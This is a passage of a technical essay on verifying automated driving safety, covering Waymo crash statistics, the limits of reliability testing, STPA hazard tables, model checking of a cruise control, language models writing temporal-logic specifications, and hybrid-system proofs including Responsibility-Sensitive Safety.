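Jang (2026) raises a better objection in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (ADS stands for automated driving system). Nobody is aboard in about half of driverless crashes, while a human-driven car always contains someone who could get hurt. In Jang's data, 28 per cent of driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66 per cent of human ones. Leaving out the empty cars raised the driverless figure to 44 per cent, closing about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside,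 and that crashes that set off airbags have fallen just as much as injury crashes.

If Waymo's empty cars had injured people as often as its occupied ones, the reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82 to about 72 per cent. Also removing the correction for unreported human crashes would lower it to about 60 per cent. This is only a rough test of how much these objections could matter, because it uses a ratio from Jang's smaller sample, which includes other companies' cars. But the reduction is still large after both changes.

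The comparison also depends on which human drivers are counted. The benchmark includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving an old car with poor brakes. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re partly addressed this by looking at vehicle age in a study of insurance claims from 25 million miles of driving. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall, and 90 per cent fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021. Nobody has a good mileage figure for sober, attentive drivers, so a similar comparison with them isn't possible yet.

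The comparisons of crash rates rely on mileage that Waymo reports itself. Jang's study doesn't need mileage because it compares only the kinds of crashes. But both IIHS and Jang used crash descriptions that the companies wrote. Jang had a language model judge from those descriptions which car had struck the other. The model identified the driverless car as the striking car in only seven of the 26 crashes where the recorded contact points showed that it was. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so their crash rates are unknown.

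On the city streets where they operate, Waymo's cars have been in far fewer injury crashes per mile than the average human-driven car. The exact size of the difference is debatable, but it clearly favors Waymo. A passenger on those streets has good reason to choose a Waymo over an average human driver.

### What an average leaves out

Waymo's cars reached 100 million miles in July 2025, according to NHTSA, three months before the agency began investigating them for passing stopped school buses. Nobody was hurt in those incidents, so they hardly affect Waymo's injury record. In STPA's terms, a crash record counts losses, and a car can enter a hazardous state many times before a loss occurs.

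The formula also gives a weaker bound for a single kind of situation, because *n* is then the number of times the cars have met it. Suppose a situation comes up once in a million miles. A fleet that has driven 100 million miles has met it about 100 times. Even if the cars handled it correctly every time, the upper bound on their failure rate is 3 per cent per encounter. A rate that high would be alarming if each failure put a child at risk.

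For a situation the cars have never encountered, *n* is zero and there is no bound. Waymo's record up to June 2026 comes from cities with no appreciable snowfall, and its comparison excludes freeways. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Another 100 million miles in Phoenix would reduce uncertainty about driving there but barely reduce it for winter driving in Minneapolis. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that extra data help only when they reduce uncertainty about the particular claim.

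The formula assumes that *p* stays the same, but a software update can change it overnight in every car. The release behind the school-bus recall reached most of the fleet after the 100 million miles, so the problem it caused could not have shown up in those miles. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because each release alone would have too few crashes for a firm comparison.

If a software release doubled the rate of injury crashes, Waymo would need about 14 million miles of driving for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change from crash counts alone. Its fleet drove roughly four million miles a week in the spring of 2026, so this would take three or four weeks. Detecting a doubling of serious injuries would take more than 800 million miles, or about four years, and Waymo would have replaced the software many times by then. But its engineers can study individual incidents without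 waiting for a statistically significant number of them.

### Failure rates too low to measure

Aircraft software has to meet a much stricter standard. In the early 1990s, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a requirement that a system have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. At that rate, about one failure in 10 billion hours, running a single copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. The American road death rate is about one per 3.7 million hours at 25 mph, so a large taxi fleet may be able to measure it.

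Testing can still take too long if engineers repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an experimental program whose probability of failure per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six successive versions. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 repairs, but testers would need about 340,000 years just to find the twenty-third fault.

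Engineers also cannot assume that separately written versions of a program will fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if the programmers made similar mistakes, the true rate might be once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure in either case.

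Butler and Finelli's argument has limits, some of which they state. It concerns failure rates below about one in 10 million hours, and it is weaker for programs that act rarely. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers can reach the same standard in about 16 months. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

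The argument also applies to experiments meant to show that formal verification works better. Experiments can compare it with other methods on moderately reliable software, but they can't show that it produces software that fails once in 10 billion hours, because nobody could run the test for long enough. At that level, the case for formal verification has to rest on the reasoning behind the proof and on how well the proof's assumptions match the machine.

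### Simulation and chosen scenarios

Car developers can avoid much of the wait for rare situations by creating them. If a situation comes up once in a million miles and a simulated car handles 3,000 varied examples of it without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is one per 1,000 encounters, or one per billion miles. Establishing that bound on the road would take 3 billion miles. Developers can also rerun the same examples on every new release before it goes on the road.

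This works only if the simulator behaves like the road and the 3,000 examples resemble those real cars will meet. The frequency of one in a million miles must also be estimated, usually from road data. To estimate total risk, a developer must multiply each situation's frequency by its failure rate and add up the results. The total leaves out every situation missing from the list.

One way to get realistic examples is to replay real crashes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its simulated car in the place of one of the drivers. The car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is encouraging evidence about deaths, which the mileage can't yet provide. But the simulations covered only situations in which human drivers had crashed. Uber's software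 discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions when it reclassified her as a bicycle. Human drivers don't make that kind of error, so replaying their crashes is unlikely to reveal it.

Another way is to describe a dangerous situation and have a program generate it. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Huawei, start from a description such as another car cutting in too closely. A language model turns the description into a specification in signal temporal logic, a form of temporal logic that can express distances in metres and deadlines in seconds. Their program then changes an ordinary traffic scene as little as possible to satisfy the specification.

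The method first plans the other car's move as if the car under test would not react. It then checks whether the car under test could respond legitimately once the danger is visible, and keeps the scene only if it could. This excludes crashes that no driver could have avoided, which would reveal little about the software. The method produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 pre-crash types that the public driving data could represent. Driving software trained on data failed more often in the generated scenes than in the originals, and further training on the new scenes reduced its failures.

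Each scene the generator creates contains only one attacking car, so it doesn't cover two drivers making mistakes at once. Cars follow simple equations of motion with fixed limits on acceleration and turning. The software under test receives the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly, because the method doesn't simulate sensors. The method can therefore test whether a car brakes in time when a vehicle cuts in, but not whether its cameras will recognise a bus's flashing lights.

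## Adaptive cruise control, from hazard analysis to model checking

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at the driver's chosen speed and slows it down when a radar detects a slower vehicle ahead. It has few commands and one obvious danger, so it is a convenient example for following a safety constraint from hazard analysis to a checked design. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* lists it among the early applications of a formal version of STPA.

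### Unsafe commands as data

In an ordinary STPA, unsafe control actions are English sentences, so software can do little with them. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, gave them a fixed form with four parts: controller, type, command and context. The type is either "provided" or "not provided", and extra columns record whether the command would be hazardous if it came too early or too late. The context is a set of conditions, each giving one variable a value. In "The train door controller provides the open door command while the train is moving", the controller is the door controller, the type is "provided", the command is "open doors", and the context is that "train motion" has the value "moving".

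A program can then generate every combination of values, and the analyst decides which are hazardous. Thomas calls this "a trimming exercise" because the analyst only has to remove the harmless combinations.

Consider an invented cruise control with two hazards. The car can get too close to the vehicle ahead, or it can brake when the vehicle behind is too close to stop in time. Three variables matter: whether the car is closing on the vehicle ahead (two values), the gap between them in seconds (three values), and whether another vehicle is close behind (two values). Multiplying 2 × 3 × 2 gives 12 contexts for the command "brake":

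| Gap ahead | Closing? | Nobody close behind | Vehicle close behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | Yes | Required | Conflict |
| Under 1 second | No | Required | Conflict |
| 1 to 2 seconds | Yes | Required | Conflict |
| 1 to 2 seconds | No | Optional | Forbidden |
| Over 2 seconds | Yes | Optional | Forbidden |
| Over 2 seconds | No | Optional | Forbidden |

Braking is required where leaving it out causes a hazard, and forbidden where braking itself causes one. Let HP(C) mean that providing the command in context C is hazardous, and HNP(C) that not providing it is. The requirements are consistent only if this holds for every context:

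HP(C) → not HNP(C)

Three contexts fail the test. A program could find these three from the table, whereas the analyst had to spot the delivery robot's conflict unaided. The designers might give priority to the gap ahead, and make the car keep a longer gap whenever another vehicle is following closely, so that it seldom has to brake hard.

Thomas's software can also generate requirements from the same data. For the train, it generated requirements that the doors open when the train has stopped in an emergency, and when it has stopped and the doors are closing on a person. It did not generate a requirement to open them at an ordinary platform stop, because keeping passengers on board is not one of the hazards. Thomas adds such functional requirements separately, and a further check identifies any commands that the system needs to do its job but that would be hazardous.

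These checks depend on the accuracy of the analyst's entries. If there is a fire on a moving train, passengers could fall out if the doors open or be trapped if they stay shut. Thomas's tables mark only opening the doors as hazardous, on the assumption that passengers can escape to the next carriage. The consistency check therefore finds no conflict, even if the next carriage is full.

The choice of variables matters just as much. In the cruise control table, braking is optional when the gap is over two seconds. But a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) needs about 64 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, and a two-second gap is only 60 metres. If the vehicle ahead is a stationary lorry, a car that waits until the gap is two seconds before braking will hit it. The table needs to include closing speed, and trimming the table would not reveal that omission.

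Tables for real systems also grow quickly. *A comprehensive safety engineering approach for software-intensive systems based on STPA* (Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and Leveson, 2015) has 72 contexts for a cruise control's "accelerate" command. A pairwise algorithm, which keeps enough rows for every pair of values to appear at least once, cut these to 12, and removing contexts in which the system would be off left six. Pairwise selection can lose a conflict that depends on three values. From the table above, it could keep "1 to 2 seconds, closing, nobody behind" and "1 to 2 seconds, not closing, vehicle behind" but drop "1 to 2 seconds, closing, vehicle behind", where the conflict arises.

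### Writing the constraint in temporal logic

A temporal logic formula is true or false of a run, which is a sequence of states. The operator G means "always" and F means "eventually". Signal temporal logic adds time bounds to these operators, so F[0, 0.5] means "at some point within the next half-second".

Let "small" stand for any context in which the table requires braking. The obvious translation of the constraint is:

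G (small → brake)

This means that the car is braking at every moment when the gap is small. No real car can do that, because when another driver cuts in, the gap is already small before the radar measures it and the car can brake. A model checker would therefore reject every design, including good ones.

Using "eventually" instead gives G (small → F brake), which a car could satisfy by braking an hour after the crash. The constraint needs a deadline:

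G (small → F[0, 0.5] (brake or not small))

The words "or not small" cover a driver who cuts in and immediately leaves again. A controller could still satisfy the formula by tapping the brakes twice a second, so a full specification would also require the car to keep braking until the gap is safe. Whether half a second is soon enough depends on speeds and distances, and settling that requires proofs about continuous motion.

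### A search by hand

A small model of the cruise control needs only three facts: whether the gap is safe or small, what the controller has recorded about the gap, and whether the brake is on. Each step lasts a quarter of a second. During a step, the radar copies the current gap into the controller's record, while the controller sets the brake according to the previous record. The gap can change or stay the same, because the model does not restrict what other drivers do.

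The search starts with a safe gap, a correct record and the brake off. Only two states can follow, one with a safe gap and one with a small gap. If the gap becomes small, the record updates one step later and the brake comes on one step after that. The brake therefore comes on half a second after the gap becomes small, which just meets the deadline. The search covers every reachable state and finds no violation.

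Real radars sometimes miss a reading. Suppose the controller then keeps its old record. Four states can now follow the one with the small gap, because the radar may or may not miss a reading and the other car may or may not leave. One of these branches leads to a counterexample:

| Time | Gap | Record | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Safe | Safe | Off |
| 0.25 s | Small | Safe | Off |
| 0.5 s | Small | Safe (reading missed) | Off |
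| 0.75 s | Small | Small | Off |

The gap has been small for half a second, and the car still isn't braking.

One repair is to record a missed reading as "small". The formula then holds in every run, but the car also brakes whenever the radar misses a reading, even if the road ahead is empty, which is dangerous if someone is close behind. The engineer therefore adds a second constraint, that the brake may be on only if the gap has been small at some point in the last half-second. The repair violates this second constraint after two steps.

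A better repair is to read the radar eight times a second and keep the old record after a miss. The deadline is now four steps away. The model must also count consecutive misses, which the engineer assumes never exceed two, so the number of combinations rises from eight to 24. In the worst case, the radar misses two readings and gets the third, and the brake comes on one step later, exactly on time. Both constraints now hold in every run.

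They hold only under the assumption about missed readings. Three misses in a row would break the deadline, and mud on the radar could cause hundreds. The analyst should add that possibility to the STPA as a loss scenario. The car can also count misses while driving, and it must give control back to the driver if there are too many.

### Handing over to the driver with Event-B

Returning control to the driver creates a new unsafe control action, in which the car hands over before the driver is ready. An engineer could add this action to the model and check it again. Engineers can also go from STPA to a verified design using Event-B, a modelling language. They start with a very simple model, add detail in stages called refinements, and prove that each stage is consistent with the one before.

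An Event-B model has variables and events that change them. Each event has a guard, a condition that must be true before the event can happen. The model also has invariants, statements that no event may make false. Software generates the statements that must be proved and proves many of them automatically.

For a hypothetical handover system, the first model could have a single event that passes control from the car to the driver. The STPA constraint that the driver must be ready becomes the event's guard. The first refinement splits the handover into a request, the driver's response and the car's release of control. The engineer must then prove that the original guard is true whenever the car releases control.

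Suppose the engineer has the car hand over control ten seconds after the request. The proof fails because the driver may still not be ready. They might be watching a phone, as Uber's operator was in Tempe. The engineer could instead have the car hand over control only when a sensor detects hands on the wheel, and pull over if that hasn't happened within ten seconds. The proof would still need an explicit assumption that a driver with hands on the wheel is ready. This assumption is about what a sensor reading means, like the assumption in the delivery robot example that a pressed switch meant a closed door. An analyst can question it in a loss scenario.

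Like the proof about the delivery robot's bolt, this one can cover any number of handovers and delays of any length. But Event-B proofs usually show only that bad things never happen. A car that never handed over control would pass, so the engineer has to show separately that a ready driver eventually gets it.

### Two LEGO robots

*A System-Theoretic Safety Engineering Approach for Software-Intensive Systems* (Abdulkhaleq, 2017) follows a cruise control program written in C from STPA to model checking. The program drove a LEGO robot that followed a second robot and measured the distance between them with an ultrasonic sensor. The process model had three variables with five values each, giving 125 contexts for each of the commands "accelerate", "decelerate" and "fully stop". Pairwise selection reduced these to 25 per command, and the analysis found 32 unsafe scenarios across the three commands.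 The XSTAMPP tool translated the resulting requirements into temporal logic.

Abdulkhaleq first checked a diagram of the software's intended behaviour. The model checker NuSMV verified a model with more than 2 × 10¹⁷ states in 0.29 seconds because it represents large sets of states as logical expressions instead of visiting each state. Abdulkhaleq explains that every formula passed because the model had been built from the same requirements as the formulas. The clean result in the 2015 paper has the same explanation. Such a check can catch mistakes made in drawing the diagram, but it provides little evidence about the program.

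Checking the code revealed more. A tool called Modex extracted a model from the C program, and the model checker SPIN searched it, storing 7.6 million states in about 23 minutes. Of the four requirements whose results the thesis lists, two passed, one failed, and one had an incomplete search. The failure's five-step counterexample showed that the radar unit did not always send data to the controller in cruise mode, so the robot could have driven into a vehicle ahead. Abdulkhaleq changed the radar unit to check the system's status before sending data. Modex had left out C's mathematics library, and Abdulkhaleq had to correct errors in the model by hand, so the model may differ from the program.

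The diagram was also used to generate tests. In one, the robot starts at 44 centimetres per second with a target speed of 45 and a clear distance ahead, and should accelerate and enter cruise mode. The smallest set had 24 tests and covered all 32 requirements, but only 17 of the diagram's 32 transitions between states. Abdulkhaleq later applied the method to BMW's cruise control and selected 20 generated tests to run on the system.

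Some of the printed formulas do not match the English requirements beside them. One requirement is that the command to slow down must not come too late when the robot is following too closely and exceeding its chosen speed, but the formula forbids the robot to slow down at all in that situation. Another requirement forbids accelerating at or above the chosen speed, but its formula forbids stopping. In the 2015 paper, one requirement is that the car must not accelerate once it has reached a safe distance, but the formula requires it to accelerate when the road is clear and never forbids accelerating.

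These may be printing errors. But if NuSMV checked the slowing-down formula as printed, the design could pass only if it never slowed down in the dangerous situation or never entered that situation.

### Can language models write the formulas?

Translating requirements by hand is slow and needs specialists, so researchers have tried using language models. The models rarely get the grammar of the logic wrong. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports a system in which 93.7 per cent of the formulas were well formed but only 27.8 per cent had the right meaning.

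Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. It identified 98.5 per cent of the basic facts that the formulas needed, such as "the navigation mode is valid", but produced only 49 correct formulas. One requirement said that a navigation system had to select one of four calculations after entering a mode. The engineers meant "eventually", but GPT-4o's formula required the selection immediately. Requiring a car to brake the instant a gap becomes small would be the same mistake. Accuracy rose to 88.4 per cent when the model broke each requirement into nested parts and fixed rules assembled the formula.

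Newer models do well on short, clear instructions. In *NEUROSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 five examples each and asked them to translate robot instructions averaging nine words. The models got 86 per cent right on average, and 93 per cent after the researchers removed or clarified ambiguous instructions. Older scores on such tests call for caution, because in one popular dataset 76 per cent of the test questions also appeared in the training examples.

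Numbers and deadlines make the task harder. In *ReasonSTL*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 4.7 got 66 per cent right on an established test of signal temporal logic, and GPT-5.4 got 51.5 per cent. On a new test, where most requirements needed a calculation such as converting feet to metres, automatic scoring gave Claude 26 per cent in English. People who checked a sample of 100 answers accepted 53, a higher share than automatic scoring did, because a formula can differ from the reference answer and still mean the same thing. Models released since these tests may do better.

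Formulas with a complicated structure are also harder to get right. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) found that structural complexity predicted errors more consistently than the length of the English did, so a single "unless" can cause more errors than a long list.

Real laws have both problems. Saha and colleagues used 108 sections of Virginia's driving code, averaging 273 words each. Two models, each run at two settings, translated every text into a formula. All four translations had the same meaning for 87 per cent of the robot instructions but only 25 per cent of the laws. When the translations disagree, their system, NEUROSTAR, finds sequences of events that one formula allows and another forbids. It asks a language model which sequences fit the English, then sends the answers back so that the models can revise their formulas. NEUROSTAR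 used the operator "until" to express the duty to stay stopped while a school bus loads or unloads, the kind of rule Waymo's cars broke in Texas.

Reviewers looked at one short violation of each final formula and judged whether it also broke the law. For 89 of the 106 formulas they reviewed, it did. This is a fairly weak test, because a formula can pass it while permitting many other illegal acts. For example, Virginia's law on aggressive driving covers speeding, following too closely, ignoring lane markings and other behaviour. NEUROSTAR reduced it to "never drive aggressively". Any violation of that formula would be illegal, but a car can't use it to work out whether it is following too closely.

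A design can satisfy a formula that leaves out the danger, as with the lander's software specification. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that a passing result from a model checker gives false assurance about an unsafe plan in such cases. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models explain which phrase of a requirement each part of the formula represented, so that people without training in logic could check it. These explanations help, but a model that misinterprets a requirement may also produce a convincing explanation for the wrong formula.

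Engineers can catch some of these errors by breaking the model on purpose. If they disconnect the brakes in the cruise control model, the half-second constraint should fail, and the checker should produce a run in which the gap stays small and the car never slows down. The LEGO formula that forbids slowing down would still pass.

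## Proving safe distance for cars and ground robots

The cruise control model in the previous section recorded the gap ahead only as safe or small, but real gaps and speeds change continuously. A car at 30 metres per second travels 7.5 metres in one quarter-second step of that model, so a search that checks only at the end of each step could miss a collision. Engineers describe continuous motion with differential equations, which give each quantity's rate of change at every instant. But these equations alone leave out the controller, a program that sets a new acceleration several times a second and does nothing in between.

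A hybrid system model includes both the program and the vehicle's equations of motion. The program sets the acceleration, which takes no time in the model, and then the vehicle moves according to the equations until the program runs again. *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015) explains how to write such models for KeYmaera, a theorem prover from Carnegie Mellon University. Its main example is a car approaching a stop sign, and the robot described below needs the same proof.

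### A robot that stops short of a wall

Suppose a robot drives straight towards a wall. Its distance from the wall is *d* and its speed is *v*. It brakes at a rate *b*, accelerates at a rate *A*, and runs its controller at least once every *ε* seconds. The controller may always brake, and it may stand still if the robot has already stopped. It may also accelerate if there is enough room, and the proof will determine how much room is enough. Between decisions the robot moves according to

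*d*′ = −*v* and *v*′ = *a*

where the prime means "rate of change" and *a* is the acceleration that the controller last chose. The motion ends when *v* reaches zero, because braking doesn't make a robot roll backwards. The safety constraint is that *d* never becomes negative, whatever the controller chooses and however often it runs.

The obvious plan is to show that no step can make "*d* ≥ 0" false. This fails, because a robot moving at 2 metres per second only 10 centimetres from the wall satisfies "*d* ≥ 0" and is about to crash. The proof needs a stronger statement that excludes such hopeless positions. Braking from speed *v* takes *v*/*b* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, so the robot needs *v*²/(2*b*) metres to stop. The stronger statement is therefore

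*d* ≥ *v*²/(2*b*)

Like the statement about the delivery robot's bolt, this is an invariant, meaning that it is true at the start and every step preserves it. An engineer proves it by checking the start and then each of the controller's three options.

- At the start the robot is standing somewhere in front of the wall, so *v* is zero and *d* is not negative.
- If the robot brakes, *d* shrinks at the rate *v*. The stopping distance *v*²/(2*b*) also shrinks at the rate *v*, since its derivative is *vv*′/*b* and *v*′ is −*b*. The difference between the two stays constant, so the invariant holds at every instant of the braking.
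- If the robot stands still, nothing changes.
- If the robot accelerates for a time *t*, it covers *vt* + *At*²/2 metres and reaches the speed *v* + *At*. It must still have room to stop from that speed:

*d* − (*vt* + *At*²/2) ≥ (*v* + *At*)²/(2*b*)

Multiplying out the square and collecting terms gives

*d* ≥ *v*²/(2*b*) + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*vt* + *At*²/2)

The right-hand side grows with *t*, so the worst case is the longest possible wait, *t* = *ε*. The controller may therefore accelerate only if

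*d* ≥ *v*²/(2*b*) + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*vε* + *Aε*²/2)

The second term is the margin for reaction time. With this rule, every option preserves the invariant. Since *v*²/(2*b*) is never negative, *d* is never negative either, which completes the proof. At worst the robot comes to rest touching the wall, and replacing ≥ with > would rule that out.

The robot, moving at 2 metres per second, needs 1 metre to stop and a margin of 0.42 metres if it brakes and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and its controller runs every tenth of a second. The proof uses symbols instead of these numbers, so it covers every robot of this kind.

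### What the prover contributes

No program can settle every question about hybrid systems automatically, so a person has to help when KeYmaera's search for a proof gets stuck. A failed attempt can still be useful. When Quesel and colleagues left out the condition for accelerating towards the stop sign, KeYmaera produced a counterexample in which the car ran past the sign within a tenth of a time unit. The unfinished proof also contained the missing condition, the stopping distance in a slightly rearranged form.

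A proof can also succeed because of a flaw in the model. In another of their examples, a cruise control must keep a car from exceeding a chosen speed, and the modeller lets the equations of motion run only while the car is at or below that speed. KeYmaera then proves the constraint even for a controller that always accelerates, because the model makes speeding impossible whatever the controller does. The remedy is to use a model in which the car can exceed the chosen speed, then prove that the controller prevents it. Substituting a deliberately bad controller quickly exposes this error, as disconnecting the brakes did in the previous section.

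### Obstacles that move

A wall stays put, but people and other robots don't. No robot can guarantee that nobody will ever run into it, so researchers have to decide which collisions count against the robot. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, used KeYmaera to prove four versions of safety for robots that drive forwards along curves:

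| Version | What the robot guarantees | What it assumes about obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Static | It never touches an obstacle | They never move |
| Passive | It never touches an obstacle while it is moving | They never exceed a known top speed |
| Passive friendly | It also stops far enough away for the obstacle to stop | It also knows their weakest braking and slowest reaction |
| Passive orientation | It is passively safe towards obstacles it can see, and can stop within the area it can see | They have a known top speed, and those out of view keep clear |

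Passive safety leaves a large loophole, since a robot could stop right in front of a fast cyclist and not be at fault for the crash. The "friendly" version prevents such a crash if the cyclist tries to stop.

For passive safety, the robot must add the distance an obstacle could cover while the robot reacts and brakes. If the obstacle's top speed is *V*, the extra distance is

*V*(*ε* + (*v* + *Aε*)/*b*)

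A robot moving at 1 metre per second needs about 0.6 metres between itself and a wall if it accelerates and brakes at 1 metre per second squared and decides every 0.05 seconds. If people may walk towards it at 1 metre per second, it needs 1.7 metres. The article's table of example distances gives 0.61 metres in both cases, and its other distances for moving obstacles also repeat those for stationary ones. This looks like a copying error. It doesn't affect the theorem, but a designer who used the table instead of the formula could build a robot that hits people.

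The guarantee limits how fast a robot can drive. With 25 centimetres to spare in a doorway, the same robot can drive at 0.61 metres per second if nothing else moves, but only at 0.12 metres per second if someone could approach at walking pace. Some of the robots in the article could not pass through the doorway under the second assumption.

Mitsch and colleagues also allowed for a robot that misjudges its own position or speed, or whose brakes are weaker than expected, as long as each error stays within a known limit. For position, they added the largest possible error to the gap. If an engineer knows only that an error is probably within the limit, the guarantee is also only probabilistic. They left errors in measuring the distance to an obstacle for future work, but expected them to be easier to handle than errors in the robot's own position.

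A robot that never moved would satisfy all four versions. Mitsch and colleagues therefore proved separately that a safe robot can reach a destination and cross an intersection. The second proof assumes that the other vehicle keeps moving, since the robot cannot cross a permanently blocked intersection. KeYmaera automated 85 per cent of the proof steps in the project, while people supplied the invariants and simplified some of the algebra.

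### A motorway full of cars

A car following another car is in a better position than a robot facing a wall, because the car ahead also needs some distance to stop. Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011), in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, used this in their invariant. If both cars braked now, the follower would come to rest behind the leader:

*x*ᶠ + *v*ᶠ²/(2*b*) < *x*ˡ + *v*ˡ²/(2*B*)

Here *x* is position, and the superscripts mark the follower and the leader. The formula assumes that the follower brakes at *b*, the weakest emergency braking any car might have, and the leader at *B*, the strongest. Like the robot, the follower needs an extra margin for reaction time before it may accelerate.

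Comparing where the cars stop is enough only because *B* is at least as large as *b*. Suppose the follower is travelling at 20 metres per second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, while the leader is travelling at 10 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. Both need 25 metres to stop, so if the follower starts 1 metre behind the leader, its stopping point is also 1 metre behind the leader's. But the follower closes that gap in about a tenth of a second and hits the leader while both are still moving.

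Loos and colleagues first proved the two-car case. They then extended the proof to a lane with any number of cars, where each car only has to watch the one directly ahead. If every car would stop behind the one ahead of it, the stopping points are in order and no car can be squeezed between two others. Next they let cars join the lane, provided the newcomer leaves a safe distance ahead and behind, and finally they extended the proof to any number of lanes. An engineer who changes the controller has to re-prove only the two-car case.

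Their model assumes that the road is straight, that acceleration changes as soon as the controller sets it, and that every car receives accurate information about the car ahead within the reaction time. They left sensor errors and curved lanes for later work. The proof also assumes that every car follows the rules for changing lanes. If a driver breaks them by cutting in with 5 metres to spare, the theorem no longer guarantees the safety of the car behind.

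### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In 2017 the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed a similar rule as a basis for regulating self-driving cars. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model meant to provide a standard way to state the minimum requirements for every self-driving car and check whether a car meets them.

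Its best-known rule gives the distance a car must keep from the one ahead. Suppose both are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when the leader brakes as hard as it can, at 8 metres per second squared. The follower takes half a second to respond and, in the worst case, is accelerating at 2 metres per second squared during that time. It then brakes at 4 metres per second squared or more. The calculation has three parts:

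- While responding, the follower covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres and speeds up to 21 metres per second.
- Braking from that speed takes another 21²/(2 × 4) = 55.1 metres.
- The leader stops after 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres.

The follower therefore needs a gap of 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres. In symbols, the minimum gap is

*v*ᶠ*ε* + *Aε*²/2 + (*v*ᶠ + *Aε*)²/(2*b*) − *v*ˡ²/(2*B*)

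or zero if this is negative. It is the condition that Loos and colleagues had proved six years earlier, with the terms in a different order. If the gap falls below this minimum, RSS requires the follower to brake at the rate *b* or harder once the response time is over.

A gap of 40.4 metres is about two seconds of driving, which is what many human drivers learn to keep. But the result depends heavily on the assumed braking rates:

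| Follower brakes at least at | Leader brakes at most at | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 12.8 m |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40.4 m |
| 2 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 95.5 m |
| 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 20.5 m |

Halving the follower's braking from 4 to 2 more than doubles the gap, to 95.5 metres. On a busy motorway, other drivers would keep moving into a space that long. The last row might describe an icy road on which neither car can brake well. A developer could reasonably use it in winter, but if the car ahead has better tyres and can brake at 4, the follower needs 70.5 metres and has left only 20.5. The proof is valid for every row, but it doesn't establish which row describes the road.

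### Objections to RSS

One objection to RSS is that a car can stop faster than its brakes allow. If the leader hits a stationary lorry, it stops almost at once, without travelling the 25 metres that the follower was counting on. To be safe in that case too, the follower in the first calculation would need a gap of about 65 metres. Defenders can reply that hardly anyone leaves that much room, and that a car can't allow for every danger. This is a fair reply, but it means that RSS protects people only against the dangers included in its assumptions.

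Critics also object that a car can be blameless and still kill someone. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as a set of rules that would lead to zero accidents if all cars followed them, but many road users don't. RSS partly answers this objection by requiring a car to avoid a crash that someone else is causing, if it can do so without causing another. The distance formula also takes the positions and speeds of other road users as given, so it would not have helped Uber's car in Tempe, whose software kept predicting the wrong path for Elaine Herzberg. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, cites later work on uncertain perception, on swerving as an alternative to braking, and on fitting the model's parameters to recordings of human drivers.

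*Algorithmic Ethics* makes the more technical complaint that Mobileye wrote the rules as equations of motion rather than in a logic, so nobody could formally derive their consequences. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) fills part of this gap. It uses KeYmaera X, the successor to KeYmaera, to prove that the rules for driving along a lane prevent collisions and are optimal. The study also translates the model into Python code while preserving the proof, and runs the code in a simulator. If an unproven version causes a collision in testing, engineers can transfer the counterexample back to the model.

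Choosing the numbers is partly a political question, because longer gaps protect the people in the cars but let fewer cars use a road. In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard that specifies which assumptions safety models for automated vehicles must make about other road users, such as how hard a car ahead might brake. It doesn't set the values, so two companies could both follow the standard while one company's cars keep 40 metres from the car ahead and the other's keep 95.

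### Checking the vehicle as it drives

Even with good numbers, the proof covers only a model with three options, and the robot's software may be far more complicated. ModelPlex, a method that Mitsch and colleagues apply to their ground robots, deals with this by turning the model into a runtime monitor, a small program that checks each command before the robot carries it out. KeYmaera X derives the monitor from the model by proof, so engineers don't have to trust a hand-written translation.

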